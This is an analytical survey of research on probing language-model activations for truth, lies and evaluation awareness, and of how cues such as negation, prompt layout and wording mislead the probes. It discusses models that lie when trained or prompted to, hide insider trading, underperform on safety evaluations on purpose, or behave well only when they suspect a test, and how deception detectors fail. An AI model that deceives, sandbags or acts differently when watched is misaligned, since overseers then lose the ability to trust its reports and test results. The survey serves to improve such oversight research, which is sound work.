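Simple word statistics explain much of what early grammar probes could do, but they are little help in telling true sentences from false ones. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" and "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34" differ only in the final number. A probe that separates such sentences on many topics probably uses something the language model has learned about the world. Researchers disagree about whether the probe is detecting truth.

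### Six topics and the word "not"

The sentences about hydrogen come from Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They assembled 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five topics, they filled in sentences from tables and made false ones by taking a value from another row. ChatGPT wrote the scientific facts and their opposites. Two people checked these, and Azaria and Mitchell dropped the 48 that either checker questioned.

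The probes were neural networks with three small hidden layers. Each was trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising facts about the test topic. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71 per cent for the language model OPT-6.7b and 83 per cent for LLaMA2-7b, where guessing would give 50. The LLaMA2-7b scores ranged from 69 per cent on elements to 92 per cent on cities. The same kind of probe scored only 54 per cent on BERT's representations of the sentences, so the wording alone was probably not enough to tell true sentences from false ones.

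The probes did less well on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself. Their best accuracy was 64 per cent, or 71 per cent after Azaria and Mitchell used some of these sentences to choose a better threshold.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the experiment with a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and an extra set of 10,000 statements about capitals. They got similar scores, then tested the probes on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives accuracy in per cent at the fourth layer from the end.

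| Topic | Ordinary statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, with some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Companies | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |

Probes trained only on ordinary statements scored below 50 per cent on negated statements in five of six cases, across three layers and two topics. A probe unaffected by the word "doesn't" would get about 18 per cent of the negated facts right, because it would be wrong on every fact whose ordinary version it had got right. A probe that detected truth should get about 82 per cent. The actual score was 37 per cent, which is closer to 18 than to 82.

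Adding negations to the training data helped only a little. For the test on scientific facts, Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated statements about companies to some 16,000 ordinary ones, so only about 3 per cent of the training statements were negated. A probe could get most of the negated statements wrong with little effect on its overall training accuracy. The low scores therefore don't show that a more balanced training set would also have failed.

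### Which other features fit the labels?

A truth probe may instead be detecting what Marks and Tegmark call close association. A model may represent "The city of Beijing is in China" as a sentence about two closely associated things, Beijing and China. Association and truth nearly always agree in ordinary statements but disagree in negated ones, since "Beijing is not in China" links the same two names and is false. A surface baseline couldn't detect this cue without some information about geography.

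Levinstein and Herrmann list other features that would fit the training labels, including "true and contains no negation", "true and easy to verify online" and "true and commonly believed". Researchers can remove the first by adding negations. They can't remove all of them, because they need statements whose truth nobody disputes, and such statements tend to be widely believed and easy to verify. Researchers can't confidently label the statements that would separate truth from common belief, such as a claim about what a higher minimum wage does to unemployment.

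Wrong labels also make it harder to tell whether a probe detects truth. Azaria and Mitchell's data include the statement that humans have five senses, but Levinstein and Herrmann point out that this is not clearly true. If the label follows popular belief, a probe for popular belief will score higher on that statement than a probe for truth.

### Doing without labels

If human labels are the problem, a method that uses none might avoid it. The best-known attempt is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022. It takes pairs made up of a statement and its negation, and trains a probe to give the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that minimise

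(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term is small when either probability is close to 0, which stops the probe from answering 0.5 every time. The formula does not depend on which statement is true.

A probe that detects only the word "not" can therefore get a perfect result. If it assigns a probability of 1 to every statement without "not" and 0 to every statement with it, both terms are zero. Levinstein and Herrmann found almost exactly this when they tried the method on LLaMA 30b. At the last layer, the probe gave statements without a negation an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, and its accuracy was 55 per cent.

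Burns and colleagues had anticipated the problem and tried to hide the grammatical form by subtracting the average activation of each kind of statement and rescaling the result. Levinstein and Herrmann did the same, but it didn't work. Their reported probe had a hidden layer of 100 units, so it could use differences that remain when the averages are equal. Those differences would have been harder for a linear probe to use, but the formula would still not have singled out truth. The property "true and commonly believed" satisfies the same condition, since the probabilities that a statement has it and that it lacks it also add up to 1.

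In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) planted a distractor in the data, and a method that uses no labels picked it up. Dropping the labels removes labelling errors, but the researcher still chooses the sentences, and the method can find a prominent feature of those sentences instead of truth.

### Cleaner statements

Marks and Tegmark responded to these failures by building simpler datasets with fewer cues. Each dataset used one template and only facts that the models were very likely to know: 1,496 statements about cities, 354 about the meaning of Spanish words, and 1,980 of the form "x is larger than y". For false statements about cities, they drew each country as often as it occurred in the true ones, so a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. They also made negated or reversed versions of all three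 datasets.

They then trained probes on some sets and tested them on others. In LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements classified more than 95 per cent of the Spanish translations correctly, with every training method they tried. Number comparisons have little in common with vocabulary, so this result is much harder to attribute to a shared template than a score on another set of cities. Training on statements and their opposites transferred better than training on one kind alone. For cities, most of the gain was on negated Spanish translations. For comparisons, the gain can't come from the word "not", which occurs in neither kind of statement.

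Transfer was weaker in the smaller models. The activations of LLaMA-2-7B grouped the comparisons by surface features, such as whether the sentence contained "eighty". In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separated true from false city statements was opposite to the one for their negations in early layers, roughly perpendicular to it in later layers, and similar to it later still. A researcher who probed only one layer could therefore have reached different conclusions about whether the model has a common direction for truth, depending on the layer.

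To separate truth from text probability, Marks and Tegmark made 10,000 passages that stated no facts and ended in either the model's most likely next token or its hundredth most likely. A probe trained on these passages can learn only how probable the text is. It did well on Spanish translations, where truth and text probability have a correlation of 0.95, but worse than guessing on some sets where the correlation is negative, such as the negated translations (−0.89). Probes trained to detect truth often transferred to negated statements, which they could not have done by detecting probability alone.

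The results of interventions were less clear. Marks and Tegmark added a probe's direction to LLaMA-2-13B's activations on false Spanish translations, and measured how far this moved the model towards answering "TRUE". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model became as confident as it was about true statements. The difference of means from cities and negated cities scored 0.85, while the difference of means from the passages without facts still scored 0.70. The close link between probability and truth in this test set may explain the 0.70, but if so, it may also explain part of the 0.85.

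Marks and Tegmark do not claim to have separated truth from being "commonly believed" or "verifiable". The statements in their datasets are all uncontroversial, so Levinstein and Herrmann's objection still applies.

### A wider check on eighteen datasets

*How well do truth probes generalise?*, a study on the forum LessWrong, tried far more combinations. It used eight methods to fit about 1,500 probes on 18 datasets at ten layers of Llama-2-13b-chat, and tested each probe on every dataset. Five of the datasets were based on Marks and Tegmark's. Others used film reviews, news articles and school science questions, with correct and incorrect answers as the two classes.

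The study scored each probe by recovered accuracy:

recovered accuracy = accuracy on the new dataset / accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset.

Among probes from the thirteenth layer onwards, 36 per cent recovered more than 80 per cent on other datasets. The best probe recovered 92.8 per cent on average. It used the difference of means method and was trained on DBpedia, a set of encyclopaedia entries to be sorted by category.

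These figures make the probe look better than it is, because guessing also scores well when the dataset is hard. If the best probe trained on a dataset gets 62.5 per cent of its examples right, guessing recovers 50 / 62.5, or 80 per cent, of that accuracy. When the best probe is nearly perfect, guessing recovers only about half. For most datasets, the task was also easier than judging one statement alone, because the probe had to score a right answer above a wrong answer to the same question.

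To check whether the probes measured only how likely a statement is, the study used TruthfulQA, whose questions have plausible but false answers, such as common misconceptions. It concluded that 94.6 per cent of the probes with a recovered accuracy above 80 per cent measured more than that. In the discussion under the post, its author was not confident that TruthfulQA could separate truth from what people think is true. The results are good evidence that something transfers between very different tasks in this model, but it could be "correct answer to the question", which Marks and Tegmark deliberately left out of their definition of truth.

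### From false statements to deception

A perfect truth probe would still miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some language models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. The probe would correctly label these statements as not false.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained probes for deception itself in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and several small training sets that von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues describe in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026). For one probe, they placed true scientific facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and trained the probe to tell which instruction had been given. For another, the model played characters with a reason either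 to tell the truth or to deceive someone, and the probe learned to predict whether the model had been truthful or deceptive.

In the first of these training sets, the statement is true whichever instruction comes before it. The label depends entirely on the instruction, so the probe can score perfectly by detecting whether the model has been told to be dishonest, without distinguishing a lie from an honest answer.

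Apollo's researchers tested their probes on scenarios unlike the training data. In some, the model concealed insider trading, and in others it deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), logistic regression was the best of Apollo's methods at distinguishing deceptive responses from transcripts unrelated to deception. Transfer to a new scenario is stronger evidence than a held-out test set from the same source. But an insider-trading story differs from an unrelated conversation in many ways besides deception, and Smith and colleagues doubt that models in such fictional scenarios are deceiving anyone.

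In *Liars' Bench*, a test collection, Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) avoided part of that problem by studying lies, which they define as statements the model believes to be false. They tested Apollo's probes and, as von Klinski and colleagues report, showed that the probes can fail to generalise.

### Flat-earthers and square brackets

Von Klinski and colleagues ran the most informative test of the cue explanation. They had Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answer questions about facts, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who denies them, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Party member from *1984*. The dataset has 8,916 responses, split evenly between the assistant and 15 characters. A response counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an assistant. Under this definition, a model that plays a flat-earther as instructed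 is lying, which is a debatable use of the word, but anyone can check the label.

In the raw data, all the false answers follow instructions to play a character, so the instructions reveal the label. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed both the true and the false answer after the same character instructions, so that a probe can't use the instructions to tell the two answers apart.

They built three more datasets in which one suspected cue points the wrong way:

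- **Text probability.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model finds the false answer more likely.
- **A character's belief.** The model plays someone who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, and who may or may not say so.
- **Compliance.** The model must answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks this rule, and the false answer, "[11]", follows it.

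The table gives the AUROC for six of the ten probes tested on Llama 3.3 70B. A score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rate the false answer as more truthful.

| What the probe was trained on | Characters, own instructions | Characters, same instructions | Text probability | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
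| True facts after honest or dishonest instructions (Apollo) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-played honesty and deception (Apollo) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, plus questions the model must answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

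The result in the second row fits a weakness in that probe's training data, where the instructions predicted the label. The probe separated answers well when the instructions differed, but scored slightly below chance when the instructions were the same. The probe based on "Did you lie?" had the same weakness, and its score fell even further. The probe in the fifth row was trained on honest and dishonest examples that shared the same instructions, and its score barely changed.

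Von Klinski and colleagues trained the probe in the last row themselves. Its training data include yes-or-no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, so the true answer violates the instruction and is improbable. They acknowledge that perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, because they designed the training data to break these links. The score of 0.976 on characters is better evidence, because the training data contain no characters.

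The evidence that compliance caused the failures is weaker. If it did, the probes most misled by the square brackets should have done worst on characters, because a true answer also disobeys the instructions when the model is supposed to be a flat-earther. But the probe with the lowest compliance score in the table, 0.032, had an AUROC of 0.901 on characters. The model may represent obeying a formatting rule and staying in character differently. The closest comparison is between the first and last rows, which differ mainly in the added questions and a third topic of facts. The score on characters rose from 0.885 to 0.976, which is a real improvement, though the first probe already worked fairly well.

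A probe can pass tests for known cues and still fail elsewhere. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe had a nearly perfect AUROC on all three cue tests, but only 0.171 on characters with the same instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that there are probably other cues still to be found, and that these might make their own probe fail too.

### Lies that the model was trained to tell

All of these lies came from characters that a prompt had assigned. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) also trained 13 reasoning models to lie, and searched the models' written reasoning for evidence of what they believed. They compared four detectors: a monitor that reads the reasoning, an Apollo probe, their own probe based on the question "Did you lie?", and a classifier that uses the probabilities of the model's answers.

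The detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie. When the lying came from training, both probes and the probability classifier performed much worse. Cooney and colleagues conclude that existing detectors can't support confident claims about whether a model is lying, though they may be useful alongside other methods.

This matters more for safety than the failure on flat-earthers, because developers who worry about deception usually worry about a model that lies without being told to. It also limits how optimistic we can be about earlier results. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) responded to the negation failure with a classifier that they report detected "more complex real-world lies" with 95 per cent accuracy, but a high score on one collection of lies has not so far been a good guide to the score on another.

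### A misleading cue or several notions of truth?

A truth probe can fail on new data because it learned a spurious cue. It can also fail because the model represents truth differently in different domains, for example in geography and arithmetic. In that case, a probe trained on geography may have correctly found the representation for geography, and better geography data would not help it with arithmetic.

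The two explanations predict different scores on negated statements. The earlier example with two features showed that a probe relying mainly on a cue gets almost everything wrong when the cue always indicates the wrong label. Association indicates the wrong label in negated statements, so a probe that relied on it would score well below chance on them.

Suppose instead that the network has two separate numbers for truth, one that varies only among ordinary statements and one that varies only among negated ones. A probe trained on ordinary statements uses the first number and ignores the second. On negated statements it can only guess, so its accuracy is about 50 per cent. Scores well below chance therefore suggest a cue that has changed sign, and scores near chance fit separate notions better. (Two notions that happen to lie in opposite directions would also give reversed scores.)

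Retraining on both kinds of statement doesn't settle the matter. If the old probe relied on association, the new one can ignore it and use truth. If the network has two truth numbers, the new probe can add them together. It succeeds either way. The more useful test is on a third kind of statement that was not in the training data:

1. Train the probe on data in which the known cues do not predict the label.
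2. Test it on the new kind of statement.
3. Fit another probe directly to the new kind, to check that the activations contain the information at all.
4. Shift the activations along the first probe's direction, and see whether the model changes its answers about the new kind.

If step 3 succeeds but steps 2 and 4 fail, it becomes more likely that the model has separate notions of the two kinds, although an undiscovered cue could still explain the result. If all the steps succeed, the model probably has a single notion that covers both.

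For simple facts in larger models, the evidence favours the cue explanation. When Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes without any negations, five of the six scores on negated statements were below chance. Probes trained on opposed comparisons of numbers transferred to Spanish vocabulary, and the probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained on facts transferred to characters absent from its training data. The score of 0.171 on Gemma 4 remains unexplained, but it is so far below 0.5 that a reversed cue is the more natural explanation. Smaller models may be different, since Marks and Tegmark found less shared structure in them.

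The case that models have separate or changing notions of truth is stronger outside single factual questions. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single exchanges, in models of up to 70 billion parameters, but they cite Lampinen and colleagues (2026), who found that a model's representations of truth drifted very far over a conversation.

The drop in the probes' scores on models trained to lie has two possible explanations. The probes may have learned to recognise an instruction to deceive, which these models don't receive, or training may have changed how the models represent their own false statements. Fitting a new probe to some of these models and testing it on others would help to decide between the explanations, provided that the models had learned to lie about different things. If the new probe worked both on models it had not been fitted to and on prompted lies, the old probes'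 training data would be the more likely cause of the drop.

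## Do evaluation-awareness probes detect more than the look of a test?

If a language model behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested, safety tests won't show how it behaves in real use. Evaluation awareness is the ability to tell tests from real use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) report in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often. A model could also suspect a test without writing so, which is why researchers look for the suspicion in its activations.

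### From 203 questions to a scaling law

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, claimed to have found evaluation awareness in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They wrote 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", each with two possible answers. They filled in each answer and stored the activation at the answer token. The probe's direction is the difference between the mean activation for answers that indicate a test and the mean for answers that indicate real use.

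The probe reached an AUROC of 0.816 on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), half labelled as tests and half as real use. A classifier based on prompt length reached 0.584, one based on the number of special characters reached 0.598, and random directions reached 0.517. The probe's layer was the best of 80 on the same 400 prompts, which inflates its score a little. But if no layer carried any signal, the best of 80 would reach only about 0.57.

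Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features and was not simply exploiting spurious correlations. They then applied it to existing tests of deception, and it classified all the insider-trading transcripts and 94 per cent of the prompts about deliberate underperformance as tests. It also classified some real requests as tests, such as one to find the three least common values in a list. These requests resembled the maths questions in benchmarks.

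Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, used the same 203 questions and 400 prompts on 15 models, from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Their score for each model was

the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer,

so a probe that ranked the prompts backwards counted as much as one that ranked them correctly. They reported that the score follows a power law in model size and could help to forecast the behaviour of future models. They left out the Qwen models, whose scores did not rise with size, and cited reports that these models had seen benchmark data in training.

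Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, applied the method to 11 models and found no such law. Among six Qwen 2.5 models, the best AUROC was highest at 3 billion parameters (0.792) and lowest at 7 billion (0.690). In Gemma 2, it fell from 0.756 at 2 billion to 0.586 at 27 billion. The highest score, 0.873, came from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. When Manek asked this model directly whether each prompt came from a test, its accuracy was 51 per cent, and only 60 per cent of its answers were usable.

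### Benchmarks against chat logs

A researcher can label every benchmark prompt "test" and every prompt from a chat log "real use" without reading any of them. These labels record where a prompt came from, but the model receives only the text, which may not reveal its source. A student using a chatbot may paste in an exam question, and a researcher can use an ordinary chat request in a test.

The two sources also look different, and so do the two groups of SAD prompts. The prompts labelled as tests are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the others are requests from real users. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) trained a classifier on only the words in the prompts, and it reached an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out prompts. "Choice" and "choices" predicted a test, while "write", "message" and "me" predicted real use. Nguyen and colleagues used two surface baselines,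 prompt length and special characters, which were too crude to reveal how different the two groups are.

Noël trained the word classifier on labelled SAD prompts, whereas the probe's direction came from other data, so it would be unfair to conclude that the classifier beat the probe. But any direction that correlates with layout will separate these prompts, so a score of 0.816 is weak evidence of evaluation awareness.

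### Four kinds of prompt

Devbunova tried to separate layout from purpose with four kinds of prompt:

- **Benchmark items**, from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K.
- **Chat requests**, from ShareGPT.
- **Rewritten requests**, which are ShareGPT requests that DeepSeek-V3 turned into benchmark-style items.
- **Conversational test items**, which are the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about conversations.

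The standard probe was trained only on benchmark items and chat requests, as in earlier work. The four-way probe was trained on all four kinds of prompt, with benchmark items and conversational test items labelled as tests. Both used logistic regression on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests at layer 24. Results at other layers were similar.

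| Probe | Benchmark items | Conversational test items | Chat requests | Rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Four-way | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The standard probe's results on benchmark items and chat requests are weak evidence, because Devbunova did not set any of these prompts aside for testing. With only 2,152 prompts and 4,096 numbers in each activation, a linear probe could have fitted almost any labels.

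The standard probe classified 94.5 per cent of the rewritten requests as tests, although they came from the same requests it had learned to classify as real use. When DeepSeek-V3 made the requests formal and academic but left them free-form, the probe classified almost none as tests, so it was responding to the layout rather than to a formal tone.

Devbunova concludes that standard probes mainly detect the structure of a benchmark item. This is convincing, but the probe may still have detected whether the model represents its input as a test. The standard probe's two apparent failures were classifying rewritten requests as tests and the opening lines of benchmark dialogues as real use. A perfect probe for evaluation awareness might do the same. A rewritten request looks like an exam question to anyone who reads it, and if Llama also represents it as one, a perfect probe should classify it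 as a test. It should also classify the opening line of a dialogue as real use if nothing in the line hints that it comes from a benchmark.

A model has to detect that a question has four lettered options in order to answer with a letter, but it may or may not also infer that it is being tested. The look of a test is a spurious cue only if the model does not make that inference, and the standard probe would give the same results in either case.

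### Did the four-way probe learn to recognise sources?

The data don't establish Devbunova's further conclusion that the four-way probe learned the difference between tests and real use, because every real-use example derives from ShareGPT and no test example does. The probe could separate the benchmark-style prompts by distinguishing original benchmark items from text written by DeepSeek-V3, and the conversational prompts by distinguishing MuTual from ShareGPT. Length may also have helped, because the MuTual lines were shorter than the benchmark items and chat requests, whose lengths Devbunova matched.

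The held-out test set can't reveal this, because Devbunova split the prompts at random, so the training and test sets contain the same sources. In the one check on new sources, Devbunova applied both probes to 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which test whether a model will comply with harmful requests. Neither probe classified any of them as a test. If the label depends on where a prompt came from, the four-way probe was wrong about all 920. The label could instead depend on whether the model suspects a test, and it may not have suspected one here, because a harmful request looks like something a malicious user would send. But then it is hard to see why the model would suspect a test in every opening line from MuTual.

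The four-way training removed most of the probe's dependence on layout, since the probe trained this way classified only 7.2 per cent of the rewritten requests as tests. It is still unknown what the probe relies on instead. Devbunova used only one model and acknowledges that some of the four kinds of prompt are approximations.

### Thirty-six wordings

Noël instead varied the wording that tells the model whether it is being tested. He wrote six descriptions of a test and six of real use, and paired them in all 36 ways. For each pair, he put each description before the same task texts and took the difference between the mean activations as the direction, so any difference between two directions must come from the descriptions.

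He then scored the directions on the SAD prompts in the same way as Chaudhary and colleagues, using four Qwen2.5 models. The table shows three combinations. In all three, the description of a test involves an oversight team watching the session live. The last column gives the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

| Description of real use | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | Correlation |
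|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent halfway through a job for a user | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A service answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private, everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would report that awareness grows with size using the first description, but shrinks using the last. Across all 36 combinations, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative. These results could explain why Chaudhary and colleagues and Manek reported different trends, but they don't prove it. Both used the same 203 questions but studied different models.

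A correlation based on four models is normally too unstable to interpret. Noël therefore split the SAD prompts in half and calculated each combination's trend on both halves. The two sets of trends had a correlation of 0.78, so most of the variation between wordings was not due to the choice of prompts. The trends could still change if a fifth model were added.

The directions also differed between wordings. Two directions from the same wording but different task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while two from different wordings averaged 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be almost perpendicular, so the directions from different wordings have something in common. The shared part could be a representation of being tested, or just the vocabulary of tests and supervision.

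### How much of the score belongs to the model?

Noël used an analysis of variance components to find where the differences between scores come from. In an invented example, model A scores 0.20 with one wording and 0.10 with another, while model B scores 0.10 and 0.20. Both models and both wordings average 0.15, so all of the variance comes from the interaction between model and wording, meaning that the ranking of the models depends on the wording. Testing each model on more prompts would make the four scores more precise but would not show which model is more aware.

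In the four Qwen2.5 models, consistent differences between models accounted for 0.8 per cent of the variance. The following formula gives the reliability of a comparison between models that uses k wordings and n blocks of test prompts:

reliability = M / (M + W/k + I/n + R/(kn)).

M is the variance between models, W is the variance from models responding differently to different wordings, I is the variance from models responding differently to different test prompts, and R is the remaining variance that affects the comparison. A reliability of 1 means repeating the study with new wordings and prompts would preserve the differences between models, and 0 means the repeat would give no information about those differences. With one wording, the reliability was 0.018. An unlimited number of test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, while an unlimited number of wordings would raise it to 0.54.

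### Directions with no content

Noël also measured how well a direction can score when it contains no information about evaluation. He took the questions that Manek had used and, for each one, decided at random which answer to treat as indicating a test:

d = (1/n) ∑ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), summed over i from 1 to n,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two answers to question i, and sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. This adapts the idea of a control task to a direction that is calculated from one dataset and scored on another.

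These directions reached 70 to 116 per cent of the scores Manek published for four Qwen2.5 models. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published score was 0.190, while the random-label directions averaged 0.220 or 0.203, depending on the prompt format. The scores are high partly because the SAD prompts differ in so many ways that many directions separate them to some extent. Choosing the best layer and ignoring the sign raises the scores further.

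Random directions can each separate the prompts even when their average AUROC is near 0.5, as it was for those Nguyen and colleagues tried (0.517). If half of them score 0.6 and the other half 0.4, the average is 0.5, but flipping the sign of the second half would give every direction a score of 0.6. A fair control therefore requires the same method of choosing the layer and handling the sign for the random directions as for the probe. Nobody has reported such a control for the 70-billion-parameter model, so its higher score of 0.816 may still reflect a real signal.

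The 0.8 per cent figure should not be applied to all language models, because it comes from four models of one family, none larger than 7 billion parameters. When Noël repeated the analysis, the models' share was 3.2 per cent for six Qwen3 models and 13.1 per cent for four OLMo-2 models. In OLMo-2, 83 per cent of the wordings gave a positive correlation with size, so most researchers would have reached the same conclusion about the trend. Noël also designed the wordings to differ, and they are not a random sample of what researchers would write. All the scores also depend on the SAD prompts, and the models might differ more consistently on a better test set.

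Noël's analysis partly supports the claim that awareness grows with model size. Across the 15 models that Chaudhary and colleagues studied, he calculated a correlation of 0.600 between score and size, which fell only to 0.561 when he subtracted what each model gains from the choice of its best layer. However, a correlation of 0.6 means that size accounts for about 36 per cent of the variation in the scores, which is far from a precise law. Noël could not test other wordings or content-free directions on these models. He also found that two of the released score files appear to have layers and prompts swapped, and that the sign of a published trend depends on which arrangement is correct.

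### Sixteen matched pairs

Heidari and colleagues built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues. The prompts in each pair differ only in whether they describe a test or real use. For example, one might begin "You are talking to a real user:" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator:", with the same task in both. The probe's direction is the average difference between the pairs' activations at the last token. Heidari and colleagues cite Devbunova's warning about layout, and argue that matching the prompts makes surface features unlikely to dominate the direction.

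The probe's AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer of each of the six models tested, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters. The test used 100 prompts from MASK, the honesty benchmark, and 100 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

If both prompts in a pair have the same topic, length and layout, a probe built from such pairs can't use those features to tell them apart, so it can't learn to identify tests by their four lettered options. But the prompts still differ in their words, and the probe's direction may represent the idea of an evaluator without representing the belief that one is present. With only 16 pairs, the direction may also depend heavily on the wording, as Noël's directions did.

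Matching the training prompts also doesn't match the test prompts. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the MASK and WildChat prompts differ in topic, style and length. A direction derived from matched pairs can still respond to these differences, because a phrase such as "AI evaluator" may activate some of the same features as an exam question.

If the probe's direction overlaps even slightly with layout, an AUROC above 0.7 could come entirely from the test prompts' appearance. As an invented example, suppose an activation has two independent numbers, one for awareness and one for layout, each with a standard deviation of 1. The matched pairs give the direction (0.98, 0.20), which mostly represents awareness. If the two groups of test prompts have the same average awareness but differ by 5 in average layout, their average scores differ by 0.20 × 5 = 1, and the AUROC is Φ(1/√2), or 0.76.

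Some results fit this explanation better than the idea that the probe detects tests in general. In several layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC was below 0.5. In Nemotron3-49B, the AUROC at the last token was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance in the rest. When Heidari and colleagues averaged over all prompt tokens instead, the AUROC in the middle and later layers was about 0.3, so the probe tended to rate MASK prompts as more like real use than WildChat prompts. A threshold chosen using GSM8K and TruthfulQA gave below-chance accuracy on MASK. Heidari and colleagues conclude that the direction of the difference in this model depends on the benchmark, which would be strange if the probe detected a belief about being tested.

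They also checked whether the probe could predict which MASK prompts would lead a model to mention being tested. Another language model, GPT-5.4, rated the responses from 0 (no awareness) to 3 (changing the answer because of a suspected test). The correlation between the probe's score and the rating never exceeded 0.19 in either direction, and was usually no stronger than the correlation for random directions. This is weak evidence against the probe, because at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses were rated 0, and a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

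The best evidence that the direction is related to evaluation comes from changing the activations. When Heidari and colleagues shifted them towards the "evaluator" side, the average rating rose by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. This result does not depend on how MASK differs from WildChat. But a direction that represented only the topic of evaluation could also make a model write about being evaluated, even if it would not otherwise have suspected a test.

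## Which checks reveal that a probe relies on a cue?

Nguyen and colleagues' evaluation-awareness probe beat two surface baselines, but neither baseline used the words that Noël later found revealed the labels. Passing a check is therefore evidence only against reliance on the cues that the check can detect.

### Can the text alone predict the label?

The easiest check to run is a surface baseline, a classifier trained on the same labels as the probe but without the activations. A common baseline uses TF-IDF, which counts the words in each text, often along with pairs of neighbouring words, and gives more weight to those that occur in few texts. Logistic regression then predicts the label from these weighted counts.

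*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) sets an explicit pass rule. A probe counts as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a classifier that always gives the most common label and one that uses the text of the question. The text features include word counts, length, the number of digits and capitalised words, and the subject area. The study reports the margin as

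best probe accuracy − best baseline accuracy.

Choosing the probe's layer by its test score would inflate this margin, just as it inflates the score.

Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, compared probes with surface baselines on Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts educational questions into six levels, from remembering a fact to creating something new. They probed four language models using 1,128 questions, 188 for each level, so guessing would give 16.7 per cent accuracy. A classifier using sentence embeddings (vectors that summarise a sentence) reached 62 per cent, one using TF-IDF reached 73, and the probes reached about 90. The text baselines did so well because each level has typical verbs, such as "define" for remembering and "design" for creating.

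The 17-point gap shows that the probes used more information than TF-IDF could learn from these questions, but the extra information could still be about wording. TF-IDF treats every word as unrelated to every other, so if "outline" never appears in the training questions, the classifier learns nothing about it, even if "list" appears many times. A language model's activations already group words with similar uses, so a probe can extend what it learned about "list" to "outline" without detecting how demanding a question is.

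Two of the study's other results suggest that wording still mattered. The probe for one model, Qwen3-4B, reached 90 per cent at the second of 36 layers, and Rizwan and colleagues found token identity easiest to recover from early layers. The probes also tended to confuse applying knowledge with creating something, although the two levels are not adjacent. Raimondi and Gabbrielli suspect this happened because both kinds of question are often phrased as commands.

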